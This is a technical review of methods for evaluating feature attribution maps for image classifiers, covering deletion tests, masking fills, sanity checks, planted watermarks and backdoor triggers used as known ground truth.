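ROAR evaluates a whole collection of maps at once, using networks that differ from the original. A deletion test gives a result for one network and one image, and requires one classifier run per step. Its main fault is that the score may fall in reaction to the unfamiliar fill, the problem that led Hooker and colleagues to retrain their networks.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) clarify this objection in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. When a single trained network's output falls after features are replaced, the replacement caused the fall. But people expect an attribution to reflect what the network learned from its data. Training data without grey squares don't determine how a network responds to them, so the response depends heavily on its random starting weights and training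 settings. In their example, a language model learns to label single words as positive or negative. Hiding the only word leaves a placeholder that never occurred in training, and every attribution then measures a difference from the model's arbitrary output for that placeholder.

*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a vision transformer correctly labels "tumor". Blacking out parts of the scan away from the tumour changed the label to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. A deletion test would have counted the blacked-out tissue as evidence for the diagnosis.

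The problem can reverse a comparison between methods. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, masked pixels in ImageNet photographs and tested VGG-16, an older convolutional network. Its score fell faster when they masked pixels at random than when they followed Grad-CAM's ranking. Taken at face value, this would mean that a random ranking locates the evidence better than Grad-CAM does.

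### Scattered and solid masks

Random masks consist of scattered pixels or patches, while Grad-CAM's masks are mostly solid, and this difference in shape alone can affect the score. The 2023 version of *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* measured this with a ResNet-50. The experimenters divided each ImageNet photograph into 16-by-16-pixel squares and removed them in different orders. "Salient" squares were those that an existing set of maps marked as important for the class. The table gives the area under the accuracy curve, so a lower figure means accuracy fell faster. The last column covers layer masking, a remedy explained below.

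| Order of removal | Black fill | Grey fill | Layer masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.181 | 0.240 | 0.577 |
| Most salient first | 0.340 | 0.374 | 0.484 |
| Least salient first | 0.582 | 0.621 | 0.703 |

When the fill was black or grey, removing squares at random did more damage than removing the most salient squares first. ResNets tend to label a photograph covered in scattered black squares as a maze or a crossword, but the most salient squares usually touch each other and form a less regular pattern. With irregular segments that followed the colours of the image, removing the most salient first did more damage than random removal, as expected. With a black fill, the area was 0.124 for the most salient segments first and 0.395 for random removal.

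Deleting scattered squares creates more artificial edge than deleting one block, and convolutional networks contain filters that respond strongly to edges. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels. Deleting 49 of them as one block of 7 by 7 squares leaves a hole with an edge 448 pixels long. Deleting 49 squares that don't touch creates 3,136 pixels of edge, seven times as much.

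Retraining has the opposite bias, as the random rectangles showed, because a new network can adapt to scattered holes and an unchanged one can't. This may be one reason integrated gradients, which marks scattered pixels, had a much better deletion score than Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 in the 2026 benchmark of eleven methods.

A gentler fill does less damage but leaves information behind, as when the blurred meadow stays green. Møller and colleagues tested RISE and integrated gradients on ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network. RISE scores pixels by running the classifier on many randomly masked copies of the image. Its lead over integrated gradients shrank from 0.128 with noise as the fill to 0.038 with blur, but the order of the methods stayed the same.

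### Generated fills and masks inside the network

A generative model can fill the deleted region with plausible content based on the visible pixels. Ideally, the experimenter would sample many fills and average the classifier's scores. The images look natural, but the average depends partly on how well the generator can guess the deleted content. Suppose covering a cow's head with grey lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.30. Given the cow's body, a generative model will usually draw a new head. If 90 per cent of its fills contain a head and score 0.95, and the rest score 0.30, the average is 0.885. The head then seems nearly irrelevant, although the classifier uses it. *Towards Improved Input Masking* warns of the same problem with a dog's snout.

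Generated fills also don't guarantee that the classifier will behave more reliably. When Hase and colleagues tested two language models of the time, averaging over generated words often gave accuracy more than 10 points lower than the best simple replacement. Images may differ from text, but the generated fills that Rong and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10 also gave less consistent rankings than interpolation.

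Layer masking, the method in the table's last column, carries the mask through the network, so it doesn't need a fill for the image. A convolution computes each output from a small window of values, and a window at the edge of a hole would mix visible values with the fill. Layer masking first extends the visible region a short way into the hole by averaging neighbouring visible values. It then applies the convolution and marks an output as visible if any part of its window was visible. In the network's final average over locations, it counts only the visible ones.

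With this change, the ResNet-50 kept an accuracy of more than 70 per cent after random squares covering half of each image were removed, and removing salient squares first did more damage than random removal. To test whether the outline of the hole still revealed the object, the experimenters masked each object exactly, then cut the mask into quarters and moved each quarter to the opposite corner, which keeps the area but destroys the outline. Of the three procedures, layer masking had the lowest average accuracy with the exact mask and the highest with the rearranged one, as expected if the outline contributes little.

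Layer masking never uses the hidden pixels, but the shape of the hole can still affect the output, because it determines which values the network averages near the edge. The visible region also grows with every convolution, so narrow holes close after a few layers. The modified network gives the same outputs as the original on complete images but can respond differently to masked ones, so a deletion curve made with layer masking describes the modified network.

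*Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* also computed LIME maps with each kind of masking and then covered the 20 highest-ranked squares with grey. Accuracy fell to 0.701 when LIME had used black squares and to 0.334 when it had used layer masking, which suggests that the layer-masking maps were better. But the pattern of the grey squares may account for part of the difference.

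### Changing the classifier or its outputs

If the problem is that masked inputs are unfamiliar, developers can include them in the training data. Hase and colleagues tested this on text classifiers. They added a masked copy of every example to each training batch, keeping the original label and a random 5 to 50 per cent of the input. Accuracy on complete texts fell by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, while accuracy on masked texts rose by up to 22.9 points. The differences between ways of replacing words almost disappeared.

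This training produces a different network, so it makes deletion tests more meaningful only if the developer then uses that network. EVAL-X instead trains a separate network for the evaluation, which may not rely on the same features as the one in use. Training on masked images also doesn't always stop a network from using the outline of a mask. One ResNet-50 in the layer-masking experiments had been trained on images with grey patches and coped well with grey squares, but it still seemed to recognise sunglasses by their outline.

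Sridhar and colleagues leave the network alone and correct its outputs. Their method, MCal, takes the list z of the network's raw class scores for a masked image and replaces it with

R(z) = Wz + b

where W is a table of weights and b a list of offsets. They fit W and b so that the corrected scores for masked images predict the label that the network gave to the complete image. With two classes, there are only six numbers to fit, and the fitting problem has no false optima in which the procedure could get stuck.

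They measure the bias by comparing how often the network predicts each class on masked and on complete images. If it labels half of the complete scans "tumor" but only a tenth of the masked ones, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of frequencies is 0.1·ln(0.1/0.5) + 0.9·ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.37. MCal reduced this divergence on brain scans, chest X-rays and images of breast tissue, and often did as well as or better than retraining. A network that labelled masked scans by tossing a coin would have a divergence of zero, so the measure doesn't show whether individual predictions are correct. However, MCal also improved accuracy on masked images.

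The correction could hide real effects, because it is fitted to predict the original label even when the mask covers the tumour. It receives only the class scores, so it can't restore lost evidence for an individual scan, but it can shift all the scores towards the label that is usually right. Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each share of hidden pixels, so the points on a deletion curve would use different corrections, which would account for some of the curve's shape. They fitted the corrections using randomly placed patches, so the corrections may not suit the solid holes that an attribution map often produces.

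### Adversarial replacements

*AIM: Adversarial Information Masking for Faithfulness Evaluation of Saliency Maps* (Hsieh, Fang and Wei, 2026) avoids visible holes by replacing each removed pixel with the same pixel from an adversarial copy of the image. (The method is unrelated to Alshami and colleagues' training method, also called AIM.) To make the copy, Hsieh, Fang and Wei change every pixel slightly, over ten steps, in the direction that increases the classifier's error. They set the limit on these changes so that accuracy on the complete adversarial copies is close to chance.

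They tested three convolutional networks on pet photographs, ImageNet and brain scans. The table shows the average share of the possible accuracy loss that had occurred as they replaced the top 5 to 50 per cent of the pixels. Higher figures are better for the attribution method.

| Ranking | Zero fill | Interpolation | Adversarial pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.763 | 0.535 | 0.527 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.762 | 0.800 | 0.724 |
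| Integrated gradients | 0.843 | 0.702 | 0.672 |

When zeros replace the deleted pixels, Grad-CAM does no better than a random order, much as Wang and Wang found for VGG-16, and integrated gradients beats both. With either of the other replacements, both methods beat the random order and Grad-CAM does best. The results varied by about 0.1 between datasets and networks, so the gap between the two methods is uncertain. But the drop in the random order's score, from 0.763 to 0.527, is consistent with scattered holes causing much of the damage.

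Hsieh and colleagues give two reasons to trust adversarial pixels over other replacements, and neither is strong for images. One is that a random ranking should give the same curve from the top of the ranking as from the bottom. The average gap between the two curves was 0.000 with adversarial pixels, 0.022 with interpolation and −0.001 with zeros. But the first k pixels of a random order are as likely to form any given set as the last k, so the curves should match on average whichever replacement is used, and the check can't detect damage from scattered holes.

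The other reason is agreement between the rankings from top-first and bottom-first removal, which Rong and colleagues also measured. Adversarial pixels gave the highest agreement in five of the nine combinations of dataset and network. On ImageNet, interpolation gave higher agreement for all three networks, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.82, compared with 0.49 to 0.61 for adversarial pixels.

Changing pixels adversarially also leaves the cow's head in the picture, with small changes designed to mislead the network. A large fall in the score shows that the network is sensitive to those changes, but it may respond differently to a photograph without a head. The adversarial images are unlike the training data too, even if people can't tell them apart from photographs.

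### Optimising a map for the test

Once researchers agree on a test, they can build methods to do well on it. Møller and colleagues train a network, Ra-NEM, to produce maps with large insertion areas. At each training step, they add noise to the map's scores to vary the ranking, keep the k highest-ranked pixels for a random k, and fill the rest with black, blur or noise. The loss is lower when the fixed classifier still gives a high probability to its original label. Because k varies, the training covers the whole insertion curve.

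In a test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four classifiers, Ra-NEM's average difference between the areas under the insertion and deletion curves was 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE, 0.374 for integrated gradients and 0.343 for Gradient SHAP. Ra-NEM had the best result on three of the classifiers and came fifth on VGG-16.

Optimising the curves is fine if the aim is to find pixels that preserve the label under a particular fill. But a high score is then no longer independent evidence that the map describes the classifier's normal behaviour, because the optimisation may have found combinations of pixels and fill that happen to produce high scores.

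The text experiments by Hase and colleagues suggest this risk is real. They included a random search, which tries many random subsets of the words and keeps the one that scores best on the test. It beat LIME in nine of ten comparisons on their version of the insertion test, which measures how much confidence the model loses when only the chosen words remain. On one dataset of sentence pairs, a model that hadn't been trained on masked texts was 1.5 points more confident with only the chosen words than with the full text. After training on masked texts, the model lost 15.4 points with the subsets the same search found. Near-perfect subsets were thus much easier to find when masked texts were unfamiliar to the model.

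Møller and colleagues try to guard against this by using several fills. Ra-NEM scored better than RISE and integrated gradients on ConvNeXt with black, blur and noise fills, but it had trained on all three, so the comparison doesn't show how it would do with a new one. Its maps also changed when the researchers randomised the classifier's weights. This rules out a network that simply outlines objects regardless of the classifier, but a map can depend on the classifier and still rank its evidence badly. A stronger check would use a fill left out of training, on images where the experimenter knows which feature the classifier uses.

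### Removing a cue partway through the network

Deletion at the input removes a region before any layer has processed it. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, test what happens when the removal comes later. They start with two versions of an image, one with a visual cue and one without it. For the Waterbirds images, the cue is the background, and the bird stays the same. They run the classifier on both versions and save the internal values at every layer. They then repeat the run with the cue, but at one chosen layer they overwrite the values at the cue's location with those from the run without it. The share of the cue's effect that this undoes is

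W = [z(with cue) − z(after overwriting)] / [z(with cue) − z(without cue)]

where z is the raw score of the predicted class. Suppose z is 8 with the cue and 5 without it. If overwriting an early layer gives 5.3, W is 0.9, and nearly all of the effect is gone. If overwriting a late layer gives 7.7, W is only 0.1.

Wang and Lu ran the experiment with a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on Waterbirds and on UrbanCars, a set of composite images in which both the background and a second object are shortcuts. They kept only cues whose removal clearly lowered the score. In 86 to 93 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset and network, W eventually dropped and stayed low. This lasting drop typically began between 57 and 66 per cent of the way through the network. In most cases, the difference between the two runs had spread beyond the cue's location before W dropped.

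The paper's subtitle, which claims that classifiers "keep using visual cues after they are removed", overstates the result. The cue was in the input, and the early layers had already passed information about it to other locations. For the transformer, some of the loss of control follows from the design. A standard vision transformer computes its prediction from a separate summary token, which isn't overwritten, so overwriting the image locations after the last layer can't change the output. The depth at which control disappears is more informative than its eventual loss.

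Wang and Lu trained a module to rebuild the values at the cue's location as if the cue were absent. Worst-group accuracy was 6.1 to 8.6 points higher when they applied the module at a depth before W had collapsed than when they applied it after the collapse.

Deleting a cue from the input captures its effect through every route, because the deletion removes the cue before its information can spread. Overwriting shows how far into the network the cue's own location controls that effect. If switching off a cell in a late feature map leaves the output unchanged, the pixels beneath that cell may still have influenced the output through other cells.

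### Claims about a fixed classifier

A deletion test measures how much one classifier's score for one image changes when a particular fill replaces a particular set of pixels. To claim that the score depends on what those pixels showed, the experimenter also needs to know how much it would drop if the same fill replaced a region of the same size and shape elsewhere in the image.

Suppose a classifier gives a photo of a cow a score of 0.95. Covering the head with grey lowers the score to 0.30, while covering a same-shaped patch of grass lowers it to 0.80, a difference of 0.50. With a blurred fill, the scores are 0.40 and 0.93, a difference of 0.53. Two such different fills give similar results, which is good evidence that the score depends on the head. Testing control patches in several positions would strengthen this evidence, since the classifier may also use the grass.

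A comparison of attribution methods can use the same moved-mask control as a comparison of masking recipes. The experimenter shifts each attribution map sideways, wrapping it around at the edges, and repeats the test. If the original map does much better than its shifted copies, its advantage doesn't come only from the shape of its masks.

When the evidence is redundant, deleting a region may lower the score only slightly even if the classifier uses that region. Inserting the region alone can reveal its effect. The area under a curve is less informative than the individual scores. For example, deletion scores of 1, 0, 0 and of 0.5, 0.5, 0 both give an area of 0.33, but removing the first region has no effect in the first case and halves the score from 1 to 0.5 in the second.

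With these controls, the experimenter could report that hiding the head lowers the score for "cow" in this photograph by at least 0.5 more than hiding an equal patch of grass. To say that the classifier generally recognises cows by their heads, she would need the same result across many photographs, including some where the head is small, turned away or partly out of view.

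## What do the methods highlight when the true evidence is known?

For an ordinary photograph, nobody knows in advance which pixels a classifier depends on, so a deletion test can only compare an attribution map with the effects of particular edits. Experimenters can also create cases where they know the answer. They can destroy what a network has learned and check whether its maps change, or they can plant a feature in the training images, confirm that the network depends on it, and check whether the maps mark it.

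### Randomising the network's weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, from the output back to the input. The fully randomised network has the same design as the original but has learned nothing. If both networks produce the same map for a photograph, the map can't be showing what the original learned.

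When experimenters randomised a network's layers, maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but maps from guided backpropagation did not, even after every layer had been randomised. The experimenters also trained networks to memorise randomly shuffled labels and compared the resulting maps with those of normally trained networks. For the networks trained on shuffled labels, guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence.

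With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible in the absolute values of the scores after several blocks of layers in an ImageNet network were given random weights. But the rank correlation between the signed scores before and after randomisation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports the same fall after randomising only the last layer.

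A linear classifier with two pixels shows how both can happen. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives each pixel its weight times its brightness. If the brightnesses are 0.9 and 0.1 and the weights are 2 and −3, the scores are 1.8 and −0.3. Replacing the weights with random values of −1 and 2 changes the scores to −0.9 and 0.2. Both signs flip, but the brighter pixel still has the larger absolute score. A black background scores zero whatever the weights are, so the outline of a white digit remains visible after any randomisation.

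Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object that a useless map can pass this test. One common measure of similarity between two maps, the structural similarity index, includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a patch of the image, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two maps of random noise have a covariance near zero, so their similarity is near zero too, and the test rewards them for having changed. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which helps gradient-based maps to pass.

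Binder and colleagues also explain why a faithful map may change little when only the top layers are randomized. If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, the layers above can't either, so a faithful map scores that pixel near zero both before and after. This doesn't explain a map that stays the same when every layer is randomized. In their occlusion test, which covers regions with blurred patches, guided backpropagation did better than plain gradients and integrated gradients.

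The result of a randomisation test also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object, and its maps for the trained network looked different from those for a random network. When an image contains a single object on a plain background, its outline may be a reasonable map for almost any network. Randomisation can therefore detect a method that ignores the network on a given task, but passing the test is weak evidence that a map marks the right pixels.

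### Planted features that the network ignores

Planting a feature in the images gives a more specific answer, provided the network uses that feature. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes a synthetic dataset with informative objects at the centre and edge of each image. A network reached 100 per cent accuracy using only the objects at the edge. An attribution map that left out the central objects would have been correct for this network, but a benchmark that counted every planted object as true evidence would have given it a lower score.

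*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) found the same problem in an earlier benchmark of dogs and birds, in which the background always matched the animal. Its designers had assumed that the background was the true evidence, but a network trained on those images was highly accurate with the background alone, the animal alone, or both. Experimenters therefore have to use the network's outputs to test whether it relies on the planted feature, independently of any attribution map.

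### Watermarks on cats and dogs

Clark and colleagues most directly tested whether attribution to a shortcut follows from what the network has learned about it. They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the collection. In the first, a translucent white watermark, consisting of a logo with text, appeared on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats. In the second, it appeared on half of each, and in the third, on none. They trained small convolutional networks on each version, with five random splits of the data and five random starting points per split.

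The table gives the networks' performance as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen dog image gets a higher "dog" score than a randomly chosen cat image. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Watermarks in training | Tested with 80% of dogs, 20% of cats marked | Tested with half of each marked | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
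| Half of each | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| None | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

Networks trained on images with the watermark mostly on dogs had scores that fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was no longer associated with the animal, so they had clearly learned to rely on it. Networks trained with the watermark equally often on both animals performed about equally well on all three test sets.

Clark and colleagues then made two copies of each of 1,440 test photographs, one with the watermark and one without. They computed maps with integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP, deconvolution (a forerunner of guided backpropagation) and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP divides the output score among the inputs of each layer in turn, working backwards to the pixels. For comparison, they applied an edge filter that doesn't use the network.

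For each map, they divided the average absolute score of the watermark's pixels by the average absolute score of the whole image. A value of 2 means that a pixel in the watermark gets twice the attribution of an average pixel. These are the averages for cat photographs, with the watermark and without it:

| Watermarks in training | Integrated gradients | Gradient SHAP | LRP-αβ | Edge filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
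| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 1.89 / 1.11 | 1.87 / 1.10 | 2.11 / 1.01 | 1.79 / 1.07 |
| Half of each | 1.72 / 1.03 | 1.70 / 1.03 | 1.77 / 0.99 | 1.79 / 1.07 |
| None | 2.44 / 1.17 | 2.38 / 1.16 | 3.18 / 1.13 | 1.79 / 1.07 |

The watermark covers 12 per cent of the image. Integrated gradients gave it 23 per cent of the total attribution in networks that relied on it as a sign of a dog, and 21 per cent in networks for which it carried no information about the animal. An engineer who saw only one of these attribution maps could not tell which kind of network had produced it.

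Clark and colleagues calculated R², the share of the variation in these ratios that each factor accounts for. The presence of a watermark in the test photograph accounted for 45 to 67 per cent, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been tied to the animal or balanced during training accounted for 2 or 3 per cent. The difference between those two kinds of network was statistically significant and in the expected direction, but very small. Moving the watermark to a random position in each photograph gave similar results.

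The watermark received the most attribution in the networks trained without watermarks. This may not be a mistake, because an unfamiliar mark can change a network's output. These networks had an AUROC of 0.898 on images without watermarks and 0.871 when half the images of each species had one. The AUROC fell to 0.847 when most of the marks were on dogs, which suggests that the watermark pushed scores towards "cat". A faithful map should therefore assign the watermark some attribution, even though these networks can't have learned it as a shortcut.

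The results for the balanced networks are harder to explain in this way, since these networks' performance hardly depended on the watermark. They could have used its pixels as a suppressor, to subtract the mark from the picture underneath. Clark and colleagues do not report how much adding the watermark changed each network's output for each photograph, so we can't calculate how much attribution a faithful map would have given the watermark. Their results show that attribution to a watermark is poor evidence of a learned shortcut, but they are weaker support for the broader claim that the maps hardly depend on the network.

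### Changing the lightness of the whole image

A second experiment by Clark and colleagues used a shortcut with no location. They took 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, stored each as hue, lightness and saturation channels, and made three versions of the dataset. In the version with a shortcut, they darkened half of the animal photographs and brightened half of the vehicle photographs. In the balanced version, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter. In the third, every photograph had the same distribution of lightness.

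The networks relied on this shortcut even more than on the watermark. Their AUROC was 0.968 on test images with the shortcut and 0.643 on balanced ones. Networks trained on balanced images had an AUROC of about 0.89 on every test set.

Clark and colleagues measured how much attribution went to the lightness channel compared with the average of the three channels. For every method except deconvolution, this figure rose when a test photograph was brightened and fell when it was darkened, whichever version the network had been trained on. But in the networks with the shortcut, darkness was evidence for "animal" and brightness for "vehicle", so the lightness channel should have gained importance in both cases, as it did only with deconvolution.

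### How far the settings explain the result

Clark and colleagues used a baseline of zero, so integrated gradients scales each pixel's score by its brightness. The watermark brightens the pixels it covers. At its most opaque, it raises a pixel's value from 0.30 to 0.86, which would almost triple the score if the average gradient stayed the same. Darkening an image has the opposite effect on the lightness channel.

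They tested this by training new networks with the colour code reversed, so that 0 stood for white and 1 for black. The pictures looked the same and the networks performed about as well, but the pixel in the example now goes from 0.70 to 0.14, closer to the baseline. For networks that had seen watermarks in training, integrated gradients gave the watermarked area less attribution when the mark was present than when it was absent. Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε did the same for all the networks, while deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the area more when the mark was present.

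Much of the effect for integrated gradients and Gradient SHAP is therefore due to the baseline. The methods do not simply favour anything that stands out to the eye, because the watermark stood out just as much after the reversal. This is still a problem for anyone who uses the default settings, since whether a shortcut appears on the map should not depend on how black and white are encoded.

When the shortcut is a known watermark, a better baseline is the same photograph without it. Unchanged pixels then score zero, and the scores of the watermark's pixels add up to exactly the change in the output that the watermark causes. However, an engineer can make this baseline only if they already know which part of the image to check.

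Clark and colleagues defend the default settings by arguing that tuning a method usually requires images with the right answer marked, which real applications rarely have. This is a fair reason not to optimise LRP's parameters for the test. But choosing a different baseline, such as a blurred copy of the photograph or an average over several colours, requires no marked images. Their results don't show whether a different baseline would have separated the networks.

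Using absolute values also limits the experiment. If two watermark pixels score +0.2 and −0.2, together they add nothing to the output but add 0.4 to the total absolute attribution. In the weight-randomisation test, the sign was the part of integrated gradients that responded most to the network's weights, so taking absolute values may have discarded the information that distinguished the networks. However, software often displays absolute values, so the experiment still applies to maps that people see.

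The five methods also do not provide five independent confirmations. With a single baseline, Gradient SHAP estimates integrated gradients, which is why their figures are almost the same. LRP-ε is closely related too. Adebayo and colleagues cite a proof that it equals the input times the gradient in certain networks without bias terms.

LIME and KernelSHAP were not tested. They don't give a pixel a higher score just because its value is far from zero, but they could still highlight a harmless watermark if covering it with the fill changed the output. Other experiments with planted features do include LIME, but they don't make this comparison between networks that learned different things about the same watermark.

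### Removing the trigger of a backdoor attack

In a backdoor attack, an attacker deliberately plants a shortcut by adding a small pattern, the trigger, to some of the training images and giving them all the same target label. The trained network classifies images normally unless they contain the trigger, in which case it returns the target label. The attack's success rate measures how much the network relies on the trigger, without requiring an attribution map.

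A 2023 experiment compared attribution methods on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, using two attacks, BadNet and TrojanNN. For 250 images with a trigger, the experimenters removed the three patches that each method ranked highest and counted how often the attack still worked. Lower attack success rates indicate better attribution.

| Patches removed | BadNet success rate | TrojanNN success rate |
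|---|---|---|
| None | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| Top three by LIME | 0.574 | 0.110 |
| Top three by integrated gradients | 0.618 | 0.122 |
| Top three by Gradient SHAP | 0.622 | 0.122 |
| Top three by KernelSHAP | 0.910 | 0.650 |
| Top three by the experimenters' own method | 0.042 | 0.038 |

The BadNet attack still worked on more than half of the images even when the parts that LIME or integrated gradients highlighted were removed. A masking recipe based on either method would therefore hide enough of the shortcut to stop it working in only about 40 per cent of the images that contain it. With 250 images, chance could explain the difference between LIME and integrated gradients, but not KernelSHAP's worse result.

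KernelSHAP's poor result is surprising because KernelSHAP and LIME had almost the same insertion scores (50.5 and 50.6 out of 100) when the experimenters tested both with a ResNet-18 on ImageNet. The images were different, but the contrast suggests that two methods can score almost the same on an insertion test and still differ widely in how well they remove a particular shortcut.

The experimenters' own method scores whole segments from a separate segmentation model, which should help when the trigger is a compact patch. But three large segments are more likely than three small ones to cover the trigger by chance, so the comparison also needs randomly chosen segments of the same sizes as a control. If the masked images are used for training, it also matters whether the object is still recognisable, which the attack's success rate does not measure.

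### Five kinds of artefact

Backdoor triggers and watermarks are both compact marks. Zhou and colleagues planted a wider range of features. They collected photographs of similar bird species and assigned the labels at random, so the birds carried no information about the labels. They then altered part of every image in one class by blurring it, changing its brightness, shifting its hue, adding noise or adding a watermark. A network could do better than chance on new images only by detecting the alteration.

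They trained 100 ResNet-34 networks, 70 of which reached a test accuracy above 95 per cent. For these networks, they computed the share of absolute attribution that fell inside the altered region and argued that it should be close to 100 per cent. They tested plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP, and none consistently came close. SHAP did best, placing 69 per cent of the attribution on regions that covered 40 per cent of the image on average. Pixels in these regions thus got about 1.7 times the attribution of an average pixel, not far from the ratios in the watermark study.

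The target of 100 per cent may be too strict, because a network can detect that a region is unusually bright by comparing it with its surroundings. The surroundings then affect the output even though they carry no information about the label. But this would not explain why the methods did better on some alterations than on others, or why attribution often did not increase as a network learned to use the alteration. Only SHAP with watermarks showed a consistent increase during training.

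The methods also tended to highlight a watermark that was present better than the place where one was missing, although in this experiment its absence was equally strong evidence for the other class. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network detects the watermark and defaults to the other label when it finds none. LIME has a further difficulty because it can cover a watermark but can't create one. Clark and colleagues also found that the watermark's usual position got roughly average attribution in photographs without a watermark, even when the network had learned to treat its absence as a sign of a cat.

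Zhou and colleagues then restored some of the original birds' influence by keeping each label with probability r and flipping it otherwise. With r = 0.8, a network that used only the birds could be right at most 80 per cent of the time. They used the Shapley value to divide the classifier's accuracy between the altered region and the rest of the image. For a perfect classifier, the altered region's share should be at least 1.5 − r, which is 70 per cent when r = 0.8. As expected, SHAP's attribution to watermarks fell as r rose, but even SHAP did not show this pattern for the other alterations. The comparison is only approximate, because the region's share of accuracy over a whole dataset need not equal its share of attribution in one map.

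Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an attribution method before relying on it. The developer trains a network that has to use a known feature, then checks whether the method highlights that feature. The result is relevant only if the known feature resembles the shortcut the developer is worried about, which is difficult to ensure when she doesn't know what the shortcut is.

### When the user doesn't know what to look for

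Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this situation with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the images of one class. To test whether a network relied on the signal, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how often the prediction changed to the class with the signal. They called a network "spurious" if this happened more than 85 per cent of the time and "normal" if it happened less than 10 per cent of the time for every signal and class.

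They then asked three questions about plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation:

- Does a map of a spurious network mark the signal when the image contains it?
- Do maps of spurious and normal networks look different when the image doesn't contain the signal?
- Do maps of a normal network mark the signal anyway?

The methods could mark the tag and the stripes when the image contained them, but they were less effective with the blurred background. When the image lacked the signal, the maps did not reliably reveal that the network relied on it. Maps of normal networks could also appear to show reliance on a signal that the network had not learned to use. This agrees with Clark and colleagues' finding for watermarks, and here the experimenters had confirmed from the outputs that the signal rarely changed normal networks' predictions to the class associated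 with it.

Adebayo and colleagues compared maps with the structural similarity index, so the problem with noise applies here too. Two noisy maps get a low similarity score even if neither reveals the shortcut. High similarity between the maps of spurious and normal networks is therefore informative, but low similarity does not mean that a person could find the shortcut.

They also ran a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Participants rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They saw SmoothGrad maps, the training images that had most influenced a prediction, scores for the importance of named concepts, or predictions alone. Only some had been warned about possible spurious signals. Without a warning, none of the explanations helped participants detect spurious signals. With a warning, only the concept scores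 helped, and only when the signals were visible.

With a warning, the engineer knows which images to examine. If she suspects a hospital tag, she can take images with the tag and compute maps for the label that goes with it, as Adebayo and colleagues advise. She could also remove the tag and record the change in the output, which would answer her question more directly than a map. Attribution methods are most needed when nobody suspects a specific cue, but they did worst in that situation in this study.

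### Birds with removable parts

Tags and patches are added to an image, whereas most legitimate evidence is part of the object. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses computer-generated birds of 50 species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. The software can draw the same bird without one of these parts, so removing a part leaves no hole to fill. The 50,000 training images include birds with missing parts, so the network is familiar with such birds. When the remaining parts fit several species, the training label gives those species equal probability.

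Hesse and colleagues used the dataset to test 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods. They added up an attribution map's scores within each part and measured how well these totals correlated with the drop in the network's output when each part was removed. They also tested whether the map changed with the choice of species, whether the parts it highlighted were enough to preserve the prediction, and whether removing those parts changed the prediction.

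These tests avoid unfamiliar fills, but the birds' parts still provide redundant evidence. The 50 species were chosen at random from 2,592 possible combinations of parts. For a typical species, there is about an 86 per cent chance that no other species has the same combination of beak, eyes, feet and wings. In that case, the bird can still be identified without its tail. The same is true of every other part, so the output may barely change whichever part is removed. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their measure assumes a simplified network that processes each part separately.

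Another of their tests lists every set of parts that is enough to identify the species and compares the map with the set it matches best. If a bird can be identified either by its beak and wings or by its tail and feet, a map that marks the beak and wings gets full credit even when the network uses only the tail and feet. The test works best alongside the removal tests, which use the network's actual outputs.

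### From visible marks to texture, colour and shape

An experimenter can outline the true evidence when it is a hospital tag, because the tag occupies its own pixels, but colour, texture and shape often occupy the same pixels. Suppose three classifiers recognise cows, one by their brown coats, one by the texture of the hair and one by the outline of the body. The attribution map for each could be brightest on the cow. If brown coats were the shortcut, the map would mark the right place without showing that the classifier relied on colour, and masking the highlighted pixels would remove the texture and much of the shape too.

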